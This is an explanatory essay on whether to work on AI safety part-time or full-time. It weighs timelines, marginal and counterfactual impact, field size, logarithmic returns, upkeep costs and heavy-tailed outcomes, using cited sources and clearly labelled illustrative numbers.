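# How much of a working life to give to AI safety: part-time work, full-time work and the choice between them

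## What is the choice, and what are the options?

AI safety work is research, policy, communication, operations or campaigning that aims to reduce the chance of advanced artificial intelligence causing great harm. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, divides technical research on AI systems into empirical and theoretical work. Empirical researchers experiment on current systems, while theoretical researchers reason mathematically about systems that may exist later. Most technical researchers work at AI companies, universities or independent nonprofits, with the largest clusters in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. The field also needs people with other skills. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists governance, security, advocacy and grantmaking among its AI-focused paths, and its *How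 to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* argues that the field needs editors, event planners and people who make sure staff are paid on time.

People who think the work urgent fear that AI systems could come to pursue aims nobody intended, and in doing so strip humanity of its influence over the world. They also fear that governments or other groups could misuse such systems. 80,000 Hours regards both as possible threats to civilisation. The work seems urgent to them because advanced AI may arrive soon. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* calls it plausible that companies will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, within a decade. A later revision puts more probability on 2030 to 2035 than on the years before 2030, but gives neither period a probability above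 50%.

People in the field have doubts too. The guide to technical research concedes that researchers disagree strongly about which approaches work, that good technical solutions may be very hard to find, and that some projects may increase the danger they are meant to reduce. 80,000 Hours also says that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI. Even someone who accepts the worry and has suitable skills may still not know how much of their working life to give to AI safety.

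80,000 Hours published two pieces on this choice five days apart in November 2026 (*Archive*, 2026). In the first, Rob Wiblin offered seven projects to people who fear an AI catastrophe but cannot change jobs, which he says is most people. In the second, his colleague Luisa Rodriguez asked readers who could do AI safety work to switch to it fully for 2027 and to apply for several jobs before Christmas, because she thinks the coming year could be the last in which most people can make a difference. She extended the request to people already working on other important problems, such as child mortality and the suffering of farmed animals.

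Rodriguez relies on advice from Claire Zabel, who, according to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, leads that funder's team for projects that would help most if transformative AI arrives soon. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours and also funds some of the groups she recommends. The argument may still be right, but the adviser and some of the likely employers get money from the same source. Older advice from Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, was more relaxed. He thought it bad to rush into a job that is only a moderately good fit, preferred people to work "intensely but sustainably", and included advice for readers who were not ready to switch to full-time work.

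### Ways of giving part of a working life

Several arrangements lie between doing nothing about AI safety and spending a whole career on it, and people can combine them or move from one to another.

Occasional civic action takes the least time. Wiblin suggests talking candidly to friends and colleagues, posting under one's own name, and contacting elected representatives. He has in mind about a day's effort for the last of these, followed by a reminder every six months or so. None of this requires an employer's permission or more than a basic knowledge of the field.

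Some people give AI safety a few hours a week alongside another job, to study, write or build something. The Effective Altruism Forum post *changing the world through slack and hobbies* argues that people who plan for impact overlook the value of slack, a situation that leaves them time, energy and freedom to explore. Slack shrinks when children and a career are most demanding, and early retirement can bring it back. Spare hours can also lead to a job. Rodriguez describes a colleague who noticed a gap in how people find AI safety work and built a platform to match them with roles. Someone who had seen the platform recommended him to 80,000 Hours, which hired him.

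A part-time post differs from a hobby that takes the same number of hours because an employer pays for the time and colleagues can plan around it. It may mean two or three days a week at a research group or an advocacy organisation. It may also mean devoting part of an existing job to AI safety, which is easiest for people who choose what they work on. A tenured professor, for instance, can start writing about AI without resigning.

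Another option is to work on AI safety full-time for a limited period, such as a sabbatical or a few years, and then return to the earlier career. Rodriguez asks for something like this, at least from people who now work on other serious problems, and tells them they can go back to that work if the world gets through the dangerous period.

Finally, a person can give money instead of time. Someone who is "earning to give" keeps a well-paid job and donates part of the salary to pay for other people's work. How much work the donation pays for depends on whether organisations can find people to hire. Rodriguez reports that many AI safety organisations cannot grow as fast as they need to because they cannot find the right people, and that substantial funding is available for good projects. If she is right, a donation equal to one researcher's salary currently pays for less than one researcher's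 work.

### Two meanings of "half"

Statisticians compare such arrangements in full-time equivalents. UNCTAD's *FTE* defines one full-time equivalent (FTE) as the hours that one full-time employee works, so two half-time workers make one FTE. The unit also accounts for work that lasts only part of a year. In an example from *Wage in full-time equivalent (FTE)*, by the French statistics office INSEE, an employee who works for six months at 80% of full hours counts as 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 FTE. Statistics Netherlands' *Full-time equivalent (FTE) jobs* (2025) likewise includes both the weekly hours and the dates on which a job starts and ends.

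Working half-time for ten years and working full-time for five both add up to five full-time-equivalent (FTE) years. But the total doesn't show when the work happens, which may matter more than the total for someone who wants to influence the course of AI.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and it is most useful as a range of dates with probabilities. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A range that wide is hard to plan around, but the newsletter writer TheZvi warned in *AI #194* against picking one date and acting as if it were certain. Writing in November 2026, after many forecasters had shortened their timelines, he told readers to prepare for an upheaval in 2027 and also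 for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal.

The window is the period in which a person's work can still affect how the development of advanced AI turns out. It could close before AGI arrives, if companies and governments settle the important rules by then, or stay open for years afterwards. In an example from Zabel, reported by Rodriguez, the window is one year and a newcomer needs three months to learn the field, find a role and get up to speed, which leaves nine useful months. A one-month delay would use up one ninth of that time, or 11%. With a ten-year window, the same delay would use up less than 1%.

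The table below compares three people who each give five FTE-years over a decade. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't include the time it takes to switch.

| When the work can make a difference | Half of every week, years 1–10 | Full time in years 1–5, then a return | Other work first, full time in years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 only | 1 FTE-year | 2 FTE-years | 0 |
| Years 1–5 only | 2.5 FTE-years | 5 FTE-years | 0 |
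| Years 6–10 only | 2.5 FTE-years | 0 | 5 FTE-years |
| All ten years | 5 FTE-years | 5 FTE-years | 5 FTE-years |

The half-week plan is never the best option in a short window, but it always achieves something. The two full-time plans are bets on when AGI will arrive. A person who bets on an early date should also choose different work, since some kinds take years to have an effect. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of outreach to school and college students, which is worth much less if AGI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045.

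Spending half of each week on AI safety usually lets a person keep their other career, while spending a block of years on it requires them to leave that career and find a way back. But anyone in the field has to follow its news, and working half the hours does not halve that task. Rodriguez, who does this for a living, says that she can barely keep up.

### What one more hour is worth

Nobody can know in advance what a given person's work will achieve, so most writers on the subject use expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The reference entry *expected value* gives the example of a drug with a 40% chance of adding two years of healthy life and a 60% chance of taking away half a year. Its expected value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6, or half a year of life. In AI safety the probabilities are guesses, and errors in them carry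 over into the sum. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* warns that mistakes in the model and missing factors can make an explicit estimate far too optimistic. 80,000 Hours makes little use of such estimates in its own work, preferring rough stand-ins such as how important and how neglected a problem is.

Marginal value is what one more unit (an hour, a person, a dollar) adds to what is already there. A think tank with ten report writers and nobody to get the reports published would probably gain more from its first editor than from an eleventh writer, even if the writer is more gifted.

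Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Effective Altruism Concepts borrows an example from 80,000 Hours, in which a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had turned down the job, someone else would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients, so the surgeon's contribution is smaller than 100 lives. A donor's contribution is likewise smaller if another donor would have filled the same funding gap. It is often unclear how much smaller the contribution is, and 80,000 Hours holds that this kind of replacement matters only to a limited extent for many career decisions.

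The most common mistake in the debate about part-time and full-time work is to confuse two kinds of returns. Returns across the field describe how the value of one more worker changes as the number of workers grows, while returns to one person's hours describe how the value of one more hour changes as that person works more.

The usual argument for working on a neglected problem is about the field, and it does not settle how many hours a week one person should work. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* looks for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, and estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means giving AI systems the intended aims and preventing harm from systems that lack them. Where few people work, the best opportunities should still be open, and a newcomer should add more than in a crowded field. It does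 not follow that nobody should stop at twenty hours a week. Nor would growth in the field and diminishing returns show that half a week captures most of the benefit.

One person changes the field's size too little for diminishing returns across the field to make the second half of their week much less valuable than the first. Suppose the value of the field's total effort rises with the logarithm of its size, so that every doubling adds the same amount. Returns then diminish steeply, with the thousandth worker adding about a hundredth of what the tenth did. If one person joins a field of 1,000 FTE for half of each week, and then for the other half as well, the field grows from 1,000 to 1,000.5 and then to 1,001. The second step adds only 0.05% less value than the first. Even in a speciality with 20 workers, the difference is about 2.4%.

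The state of the field affects how much an hour of good work is worth, and therefore whether to join at all. It has almost no effect on whether the second twenty hours of someone's week are worth as much as the first twenty. That depends on how tired the person gets, how much of the week they spend keeping up with the field, and whether the work suffers from interruption. Advice to a large audience is an exception. If thousands of readers act on Rodriguez's request, the total amount of work in the field changes a good deal, so she has to consider diminishing returns across the field in a way that a single reader does not.

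### The quantities a decision needs

A person who wants to choose among these options needs estimates of five things: the value of an hour of useful work, the way that value changes with the number of hours, the time for which the person can sustain the pace, the cost to the person and to whatever work they give up, and the length of the window. A rough formula puts them together:

total value = v × f × (the shorter of T and W, minus s) − c

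Here v is the value of a year of useful full-time work, f is the person's output as a share of a full-time worker's, T is how many years they can keep going, W is the length of the window in years, s is the switching time and c is the cost.

The next two plans also use invented numbers. A full-time worker needs three months to switch and burns out after two years. A half-time worker produces half as much, needs six months to put in the same hours of preparation, and can carry on indefinitely. Leaving the cost aside, the full-time plan yields 0.75 of a year of useful full-time work in a one-year window, and the half-time plan yields 0.25. In a five-year window, the full-time plan yields 1.75 years and the half-time plan yields 2.25. The two plans tie at a window of four years.

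## How much does one more person add?

The choice of hours depends first on v, the value of a year of useful full-time work, because if a whole week of AI safety work is worth almost nothing, half a week can't be worth much either. People usually estimate v by multiplying six quantities, most of which are guesses.

The calculation starts with the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median expert gave 3%.

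Nobody has measured what share of that danger more work could remove, so estimators often assume that each doubling of the total effort removes a fixed percentage of it. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, which a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2026, uses 5% per doubling. The student took the figure from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%.

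One person's share of a doubling depends on the size of the field. In a field of 1,100 people, one more average worker supplies about 1/760 of a doubling. Newcomers are rarely as productive as the average worker, so the student credits a graduate with 0.3 of average productivity in the first two years and 0.7 in the next two. These estimates start from an old study of Norwegian universities, in which the less productive half of the researchers wrote about 15% of the publications. The newcomer may also fail to find a useful role. Someone else might have done part of the work anyway, so the student assumes that 30% of the contribution would be additional, and admits that this is a judgement call.

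Here is the whole chain with invented numbers, for a person who stays in the field as long as its other members do.

| Step | Invented input | Result so far, in chances per million |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 10% | 100,000 |
| Share removed by doubling the field | 5% | 5,000 |
| One person's part of a doubling, with 1,100 people in the field | 1/760 | 6.6 |
| Productivity relative to the average | 0.5 | 3.3 |
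| Chance of getting a useful role | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With eight billion people alive, half a chance in a million amounts to about 4,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% instead of the 10% lowers the figure to about 150.

The inputs also depend on one another. If a catastrophe is likely because the technical problem is very hard, each doubling of effort probably removes less of the risk. In that case, someone who combines a high probability of catastrophe with an optimistic 5% reduction per doubling is likely to overestimate how much one more person adds.

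A wrong input can distort an estimate as much as a wrong assumption. The student used a default probability of catastrophe of 0.75% and credited it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate had been 25%, about 33 times higher, and that a second forecast cited in the article did not exist. The student added a correction and told readers to enter their own numbers. The steps are still a sensible way to organise the problem, but the totals are not reliable enough to quote.

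### A published estimate and its critics

Nikola Jurkovic's *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) uses fewer steps. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The models, which Jurkovic calls extremely naive, assume that the risk from AI is above 20%.

In the main model, 350 people work in the field, the ideal number would be 100,000, and a field of that size would lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. On these assumptions, one additional career lowers the probability of catastrophe by 49 in a million (49 microdooms).

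In a second model, Jurkovic supposes that the 350 people already in the field have together lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of that reduction. The average person then averts 286 microdooms, but the median person averts only 31. In the simplest model, the risk falls linearly by 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 to 10,000 people, so each additional career averts about 10 microdooms.

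Jurkovic concludes that one more professional averts at least one microdoom on any of these models. Averting one microdoom saves an expected 8,000 of the people now alive. The best global health charities need roughly $5,000 to save a life, and at that rate, averting one microdoom would be worth $40 million.

The estimate of 49 microdooms comes from a curve in which a field of N people reduces the probability of catastrophe by 20% × ln N ÷ ln 100,000. On this curve, the 351st person adds 49.6 microdooms. The curve also implies that the first 350 people had already cut the probability by about 10 percentage points, half of what 100,000 people could achieve. The estimate is only as believable as that claim about the field in 2023. With 1,100 people in the field, the same formula gives about 16 microdooms for the next person.

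The average of 286 doesn't show what a newcomer would add either. The earlier estimate in Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) also divided the field's total effect by the number of people in it. A reader objected that the next person should add less than the average, because 500 people probably have much more than half the effect of 1,000. If the total effect grows logarithmically with the number of people, N, the average contribution is ln N times the next person's. For 350 people that factor is 5.9, which accounts for the gap between 286 and 49.

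Jurkovic's readers raised other problems. Some work increases the danger or wastes the time of more useful people. Funding and supervision are limited, so a newcomer may take a place that someone else would have used as well or better. The field will also grow, so more people will share the credit than work in it today.

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that when someone builds an explicit estimate out of guesses, we should adjust it a long way back towards what we would have expected beforehand. On this view, a very high estimate from an unreliable model is mostly evidence of the model's unreliability. He also argued that most people who make such adjustments don't make them nearly large enough.

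None of these objections favours half a week over a whole one, since they shrink the value of both in the same proportion.

### How big the field is

Jurkovic's figure of 350 is out of date. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 1,100 FTE, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. He had estimated 400 for 2022. McAleese searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. He found that the technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate, it would have reached about 1,330 FTE by autumn 2026, but there seems to be no comparable count for 2026 to confirm this.

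The count is too low for some groups and too high for others. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. This leaves out many academics and several Chinese groups. The researcher's own centre had about 18 technical staff, but McAleese listed 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, however, thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on the relevant risks. The true total could easily be several hundred higher or lower.

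Either way, the field is tiny compared with most professions, and 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* still called it "very neglected" in July 2026. Tom Milton, who runs a British hardware laboratory, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on one speciality, compute verification, which develops tools that would let one country check what another is doing with its AI chips.

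### Why a growing field barely affects the choice of hours

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a theoretical explanation for logarithmic returns in areas that contain many different one-off problems, such as a research field or a campaign for a set of policy changes. The resources needed to solve each problem vary enormously, and the good a solution does varies somewhat less. People tend to start with valuable problems that take few resources, so later effort meets worse opportunities. Under these conditions, each doubling of resources adds about the same benefit.

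The theory can be roughly tested, because logarithmic returns on exponentially growing resources should produce results at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt points to new drugs in the United States, where approvals have risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing spending, though he concedes that other causes may contribute. He also expects returns to be higher than the law predicts at the very start of a field's life and lower near the end. One study he cites found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields but with its square root in young ones.

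If the value of the field's work is k ln N, where N is the number of people working in it and k is a constant, one more person adds about k/N. Under this formula, growth from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 means that the next full-time worker adds 36% as much as in 2022. AI safety is arguably still young, so the logarithm may understate what newcomers add. If value instead grows with the square root of N, the next worker adds 60% as much as in 2022.

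Either way, the choice of hours hardly changes, as in the earlier example of a field of 1,000. In a field of 1,100 people, a half-time worker adds k ln(1,100.5/1,100), which is 50.01% of the k ln(1,101/1,100) that a full-time worker adds. Without diminishing returns, the share would be exactly 50%.

The curve matters only in very small groups:

| People already in the field | What a half-time worker adds, as a share of what a full-time worker adds |
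|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% |
| 10 | 51.2% |
| 50 | 50.2% |
| 1,100 | 50.01% |

This table gives even an engineer who joins Milton's 50 no real reason to work three days a week instead of five. It might give one to the second person ever to work on a problem, but Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithm to be wrong at that stage.

The economist Steven Landsburg made the general point about charity in the magazine Slate in 1997. A $100 donation does not noticeably reduce world hunger, so if hunger was the best cause for the donor's first $100, it is still the best cause for the second, and the donor should not switch to cancer research. Landsburg contrasted this with investing. A few thousand dollars in one company's shares can change how risky a small investor's savings are, so the next dollar should go somewhere else.

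Applied to time, the argument implies that if AI safety is the best use of the first twenty hours a person devotes to doing good, it is also the best use of the next twenty. The same reasoning applies to any cause, so someone who thinks another cause is slightly better should give it all forty hours.

Landsburg's conclusion holds only if the gift is small compared with the cause, which is true of one person's hours in a field of 1,100 people. The giver must also want to do as much good as possible in expectation, and not care about contributing to several good things or about reducing the risk that all the effort is wasted. Finally, nothing the giver learns along the way can change the ranking of the causes.

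The last requirement is easy to overlook with money, because a charity can use the second hundred dollars as effectively as the first. The value of an hour varies more, since people get tired and have to keep up with the field, and a part-timer may lose a post to a full-time rival. Landsburg was also writing about money people have already set aside for others, so his argument doesn't show that anyone should take hours from their children or from the job that pays the rent.

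### What would have happened anyway

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, applied the reasoning of the surgeon example to charity jobs in a 2014 paper, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He argued that someone who earns to give avoids much of the problem, because they donate money that their replacement would probably have kept.

80,000 Hours promoted this reasoning early on, then retreated from it in 2015. The rejected candidate may go on to do useful work elsewhere. An extra good applicant can also lead an employer to hire more people than it otherwise would, so that nobody loses a place.

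Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the successful candidate for a post would do work worth 100 and the runner-up would do work worth 90. The naive estimate of the candidate's contribution is 100, and the simple replaceability estimate, which subtracts the runner-up's work, is 10. But if the runner-up finds other work in the field worth 30 after being turned down, the field gets 130 with the candidate and 90 without, a difference of 40. If the employer would otherwise have left the post empty, the difference could be 100.

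Cotton-Barratt notes that if someone doesn't do a piece of research now, others will probably do it later, so the researcher often deserves credit only for bringing the result forward. Bringing a medical treatment forward by two years helps two years' worth of patients. In AI safety, the value of having a result two years earlier depends on when the important decisions are made. A result that comes after them may be worth nothing, in which case the person who produces it in time deserves credit for most of its value, even if someone else would eventually have found it.

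### Crowded applications and empty posts

Applicants to popular AI safety programmes have a low chance of getting in. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022. By summer 2025 the rate had dropped to 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS's review of its selection process (2026). *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (MATS, 2026) puts the usual cohort at about 120 fellows, or roughly one place for every 18 applicants. The organisers of another fellowship estimate their own rate at 3.5% and describe rates below 5% as very common (*Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*).

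An acceptance rate is a poor guide to one person's chances. Someone with a 5% chance at each of twenty programmes would have a 64% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent, but they aren't, because the programmes look for similar strengths. A strong candidate may get several offers, while a weak one may get none from any number of applications. The first few rejections are therefore some evidence about a candidate's chances elsewhere, though selectors who skim hundreds of forms make plenty of mistakes.

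Employers nevertheless complain that they can't find people. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager said at least 20 candidates in each round looked immediately qualified to go further. Yet interviewees described posts that stayed empty for months. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

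Some of this is bad recruitment. Interviewees complained of job descriptions that combined several jobs, assessors who had never done the work, and employers who would rather leave a job unfilled than risk a wrong hire. The eighteen job-seekers had found the process hard, so they were likely to stress such faults, but several of the recruiters agreed with them.

The other part is a shortage of supervisors. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They told him that a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend hire only people who can work with little help. They expected the hiring bar to rise further. They thought that within two to five years AI would reduce the demand for junior people who carry out technical tasks, while judgement about what to work on would become more valuable. A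 commenter on the interviews pointed out that nobody has checked how well the 2024 edition of these predictions held up.

Founders may be scarcer still. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that many of the institutions needed to oversee advanced AI don't exist, and that plenty of them could get funding if someone came forward to build them. He is describing what he would like to fund, so he is well informed but also a little biased towards thinking that money is not the problem.

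The amount one more person adds varies widely. A capable graduate who takes a junior research post may add only slightly more than the next candidate would have, or may take up supervision that the next candidate would have used better. An experienced manager who can take on five juniors, or somebody who starts an organisation that would not otherwise exist, removes an obstacle that holds others back. Using the same average for both cases would hide this difference.

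### The chance of doing harm

The table of invented numbers should have included a negative value, because one more person can do harm. A reader of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* argued that much past safety research had done harm because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Another reader thought that even worthless work does damage, since it distracts people and feeds false hope. 80,000 Hours recommends national security work to some readers but warns that it carries a real risk of harm, for instance by lending legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI.

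The student proposed a way to include the possibility that safety work increases the risk in the calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that doubling the field cuts the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8% per doubling. If the two chances are equal, the expected reduction is zero. The critic was unimpressed by the extra parameter, and said that nobody should start a career in AI safety unless they can explain how earlier safety work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it.

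That standard is demanding, but it takes into account whether the work helps or harms, which the 8% obscures. A person can often change the direction of their work more than its amount, by refusing some jobs and choosing projects that don't make AI systems more powerful. Cutting the hours doesn't help in the same way, because halving them only halves whatever harm or good the work does. Someone who expects to do harm has a reason to stop or to change projects.

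### When many people face the same choice

Everything so far has treated the newcomer as one person in a field whose size is fixed by other people. This is usually the right way to find out what difference one person makes. Derek Parfit defended it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an example in which a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. A would-be rescuer could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take the place, and the rescuer could go elsewhere and save ten others alone. The rescuer should leave, because the miners survive either way and leaving saves ten more people. Crediting the rescuer with a quarter of the hundred lives would wrongly favour staying.

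Parfit also warned against ignoring what people do together. If ten equally good candidates each reason that one of the others will take a job, and all ten withdraw, the job stays empty. Each was right that a replacement existed but wrong to assume that the others weren't reasoning the same way. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A thousand people may read that a speciality has only fifty workers and all decide to join it, each expecting to be the fifty-first.

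Diminishing returns also make half-time work compare better with full-time work when a large group joins at once. Suppose that 1,000 people join a field of 1,100. The field grows to 2,100 FTE if they all work full-time and to 1,600 if they all work half-time. On the logarithmic model, the half-time group adds 58% of what the full-time group would add. With 10,000 newcomers the share rises to 74%, for half the working hours. A movement that could recruit on that scale would have a reasonable case for asking many people to work half-time, provided it could find enough supervisors and the half-time work was productive.

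For any one reader of that movement's appeal, the share stays very close to 50% however many others join. But the reader should change their estimate of N to the field's likely size during the years they will work. An argument that persuaded them has probably persuaded other people with similar skills, so jobs that seemed short of applicants when they read it may have plenty by the time they apply.

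## Is half the time worth half as much?

A half-time worker in a field of 1,100 people adds almost exactly half of what a full-time worker adds, but only if half the hours produce half the work. The share of full-time work that a half-time worker produces is the f in the formula for total value. It is more than half if the second twenty hours of the week add less than the first twenty (diminishing returns), and less than half if they add more (increasing returns).

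### Reasons to expect more than half

Someone who prioritizes well does the most valuable tasks first, so when they go from forty hours a week to twenty, they can drop optional meetings and minor edits and keep the tasks that matter most. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum borrowed a rule of thumb from research funding, in which the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the hours already worked. By this rule, the eightieth hour of a week is worth half as much as the fortieth.

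The argument works best in jobs with a limited set of duties. It applies less to a researcher with years of good ideas in reserve, who has little to drop. With ten extra hours this month, they would work on next month's project, which is probably about as valuable as the current one. Working fewer hours therefore delays good work, and some of it may come too late to be useful.

Concentration is also limited, to about four hours of deep work a day according to the computer scientist Cal Newport, so a full-timer may spend half the week below their best. Whether a half-timer gains from this depends on which hours of the day they work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first four working hours of a day are worth one unit each and later hours half a unit each.

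| Hours given to AI safety | Value per week | Share of full-time |
|---|---|---|
| Five full days | 30 | 100% |
| Five mornings | 20 | 67% |
| Two and a half full days | 16 | 53% |
| Five evenings of four hours, after another job | 10 | 33% |

Someone who works on AI safety five mornings a week gives it the same best hours of the day that a full-timer does. But someone with a second demanding job has to divide their concentration between the two, and usually spends their mornings on the job that pays the rent.

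The Effective Altruism Forum post *how much can you get done if you work 4 hours* compares the total hours from working four hours a day with the time that worthwhile projects take. At five days a week, sixteen weeks comes to 320 hours, enough for a substantial piece of work. The comparison doesn't show how much more the same person would have done in 640 hours, and the author asks readers not to put too much weight on personal experience.

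In *Doing Research Part-Time is Great*, a British researcher who works in finance and does biophysics on the side guesses that someone with 20% of a full-timer's hours is between 30% and 90% as effective. A salary from elsewhere removes the pressure to win funding, so a part-timer can try risky ideas outside the mainstream and drop dull ones. People who get bored easily may also put in more hours of research over a lifetime if they do a little each week.

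Some of the support for this is weak. The researcher cites Darwin and Einstein as successful amateurs, but people remember them because they succeeded. The researcher also argues that if more time raises the chance of a discovery only from 0.001% to 0.1%, the difference hardly matters because both chances are so small, but that increase multiplies the expected value by a hundred.

The arrangement also took about four years to set up, including two years of emailing potential supervisors. The researcher suspects that part-timers take up a lot of a supervisor's time, which could be a serious problem in AI safety, where supervisors are scarce. If a junior needs two hours of guidance a week whether they work twenty hours or forty, the supervisor gets half as much research from a part-timer for the same effort.

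### Reasons to expect less than half

Keeping up with the field takes a larger share of a part-timer's week than of a full-timer's. Reading the journals isn't enough, because the field moves too fast for peer-reviewed publication, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

Suppose this upkeep takes eight hours a week. A forty-hour week then leaves 32 productive hours and a twenty-hour week leaves 12, so the half-timer produces 37.5% as much as the full-timer. Diminishing returns narrow the gap. If output grows as productive hours to the power 0.8, doubling those hours raises output by only 74%, and the half-timer produces 46% as much. With the same diminishing returns but no upkeep, the half-timer would produce 57% as much.

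The next table gives the half-timer's share for other invented combinations.

| Weekly upkeep | Output proportional to productive hours | Power 0.8 | Power 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 57% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 44% | 52% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 37.5% | 46% | 61% |
| 12 hours | 29% | 37% | 53% |

With a power of 0.8, half the hours yield exactly half the output when upkeep takes about five and a half hours a week. People can roughly estimate their own upkeep by recording for a few weeks how long they spend on news, background reading and messages.

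Upkeep isn't completely fixed, since someone who works on a narrow question can ignore most of the news. But a person who works one day a week and needs eight hours a week for upkeep produces nothing. If they judge AI safety work by three months of this, they will wrongly conclude that more hours would also be wasted.

Earning to give has a different kind of fixed cost, the donor's living expenses. A donor who needs 60% of a full-time salary to live on can give away the other 40%. If they work 20% fewer hours for 20% less pay, they can give only 20% of the original salary, so the donation halves. At half-time they can't give anything. A donor who gives a fixed percentage of income avoids this effect, because they cut their own spending too.

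Researchers also lose time getting back into a problem after a break. If this takes an hour each day, someone who works five mornings a week loses five of their twenty hours, while someone who works two and a half full days loses three. Working only in the mornings therefore makes the best use of concentration but leaves less time for immersion.

Experience could matter more than either over several years, because hours spent on a subject make later hours more productive. If the value of an hour were proportional to all the hours the person had worked so far, someone who worked half-time throughout would produce only a quarter as much as a full-timer over the same period. They would work half as many hours, and each would be worth half as much. Experience rarely has that strong an effect. If the value of an hour grows with accumulated hours to the power 0.3, the half-timer produces 41% as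 much as the full-timer.

AI may strengthen this effect. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two simplified models. In the additive model, AI systems do research alongside people, and human research becomes a small part of the total. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the work of many AI systems, so the results depend on how well those people understand the subject. Someone who has spent years immersed in a problem would then get much more out of the same AI systems than someone who follows it at weekends. If the additive model is right, the extra immersion will be worth much less.

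### Does a heavy tail punish shorter hours?

In many fields, a few people seem to achieve far more than everyone else, a pattern statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, thinking of academic research and founding a start-up, asked whether working 20% less would then reduce a person's expected impact by more than 20%. To leave tiredness out of the question, the user assumed that the missing hours would go to useless work rather than rest.

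The user saw arguments on both sides. Perhaps only people working at full capacity reach the top, so a small cut in hours ruins the chance of an exceptional result. Or perhaps talent and luck decide who gets there, and the same cut would reduce the value of the work by about 20%.

One reply offered a model. Let h be the number of hours, and let the logarithm of a person's impact follow a bell curve with mean m(h) and spread s. Impact then has a lognormal distribution, in which most people achieve fairly little and a few achieve a great deal. Expected impact is

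exp(m(h) + s²/2)

A larger s makes the tail heavier. The top 1% of people account for about 9% of all impact when s = 1 and about 37% when s = 2.

To compare a shorter week, h₁, with a longer one, h₂, divide one expected impact by the other. If s doesn't depend on hours, it cancels, and the ratio is

exp(m(h₁) − m(h₂))

So a heavy tail alone doesn't change the share of expected impact lost by cutting hours. If m(h) is the logarithm of h, expected impact is proportional to hours, and a 20% cut in hours reduces it by exactly 20% whether s is 1 or 2. The same is true of any other distribution if the cut multiplies every possible outcome by 0.8. A tail heavier than the lognormal would make the loss larger than 20%, as the reply suggested, only if longer hours also made the tail heavier.

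When people cut their hours, their chance of an exceptional result falls faster than their expected impact. Suppose that, with s = 2, 1% of full-timers reach a certain level of impact. If they all cut their hours by 20%, 0.74% reach it, a fall of 26%. Expected impact falls by just 20% because those who narrowly miss that level still achieve nearly as much. The forum post *Epistemic status* claims that working incredibly hard raises the chance of such successes. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that returns to hours are increasing.

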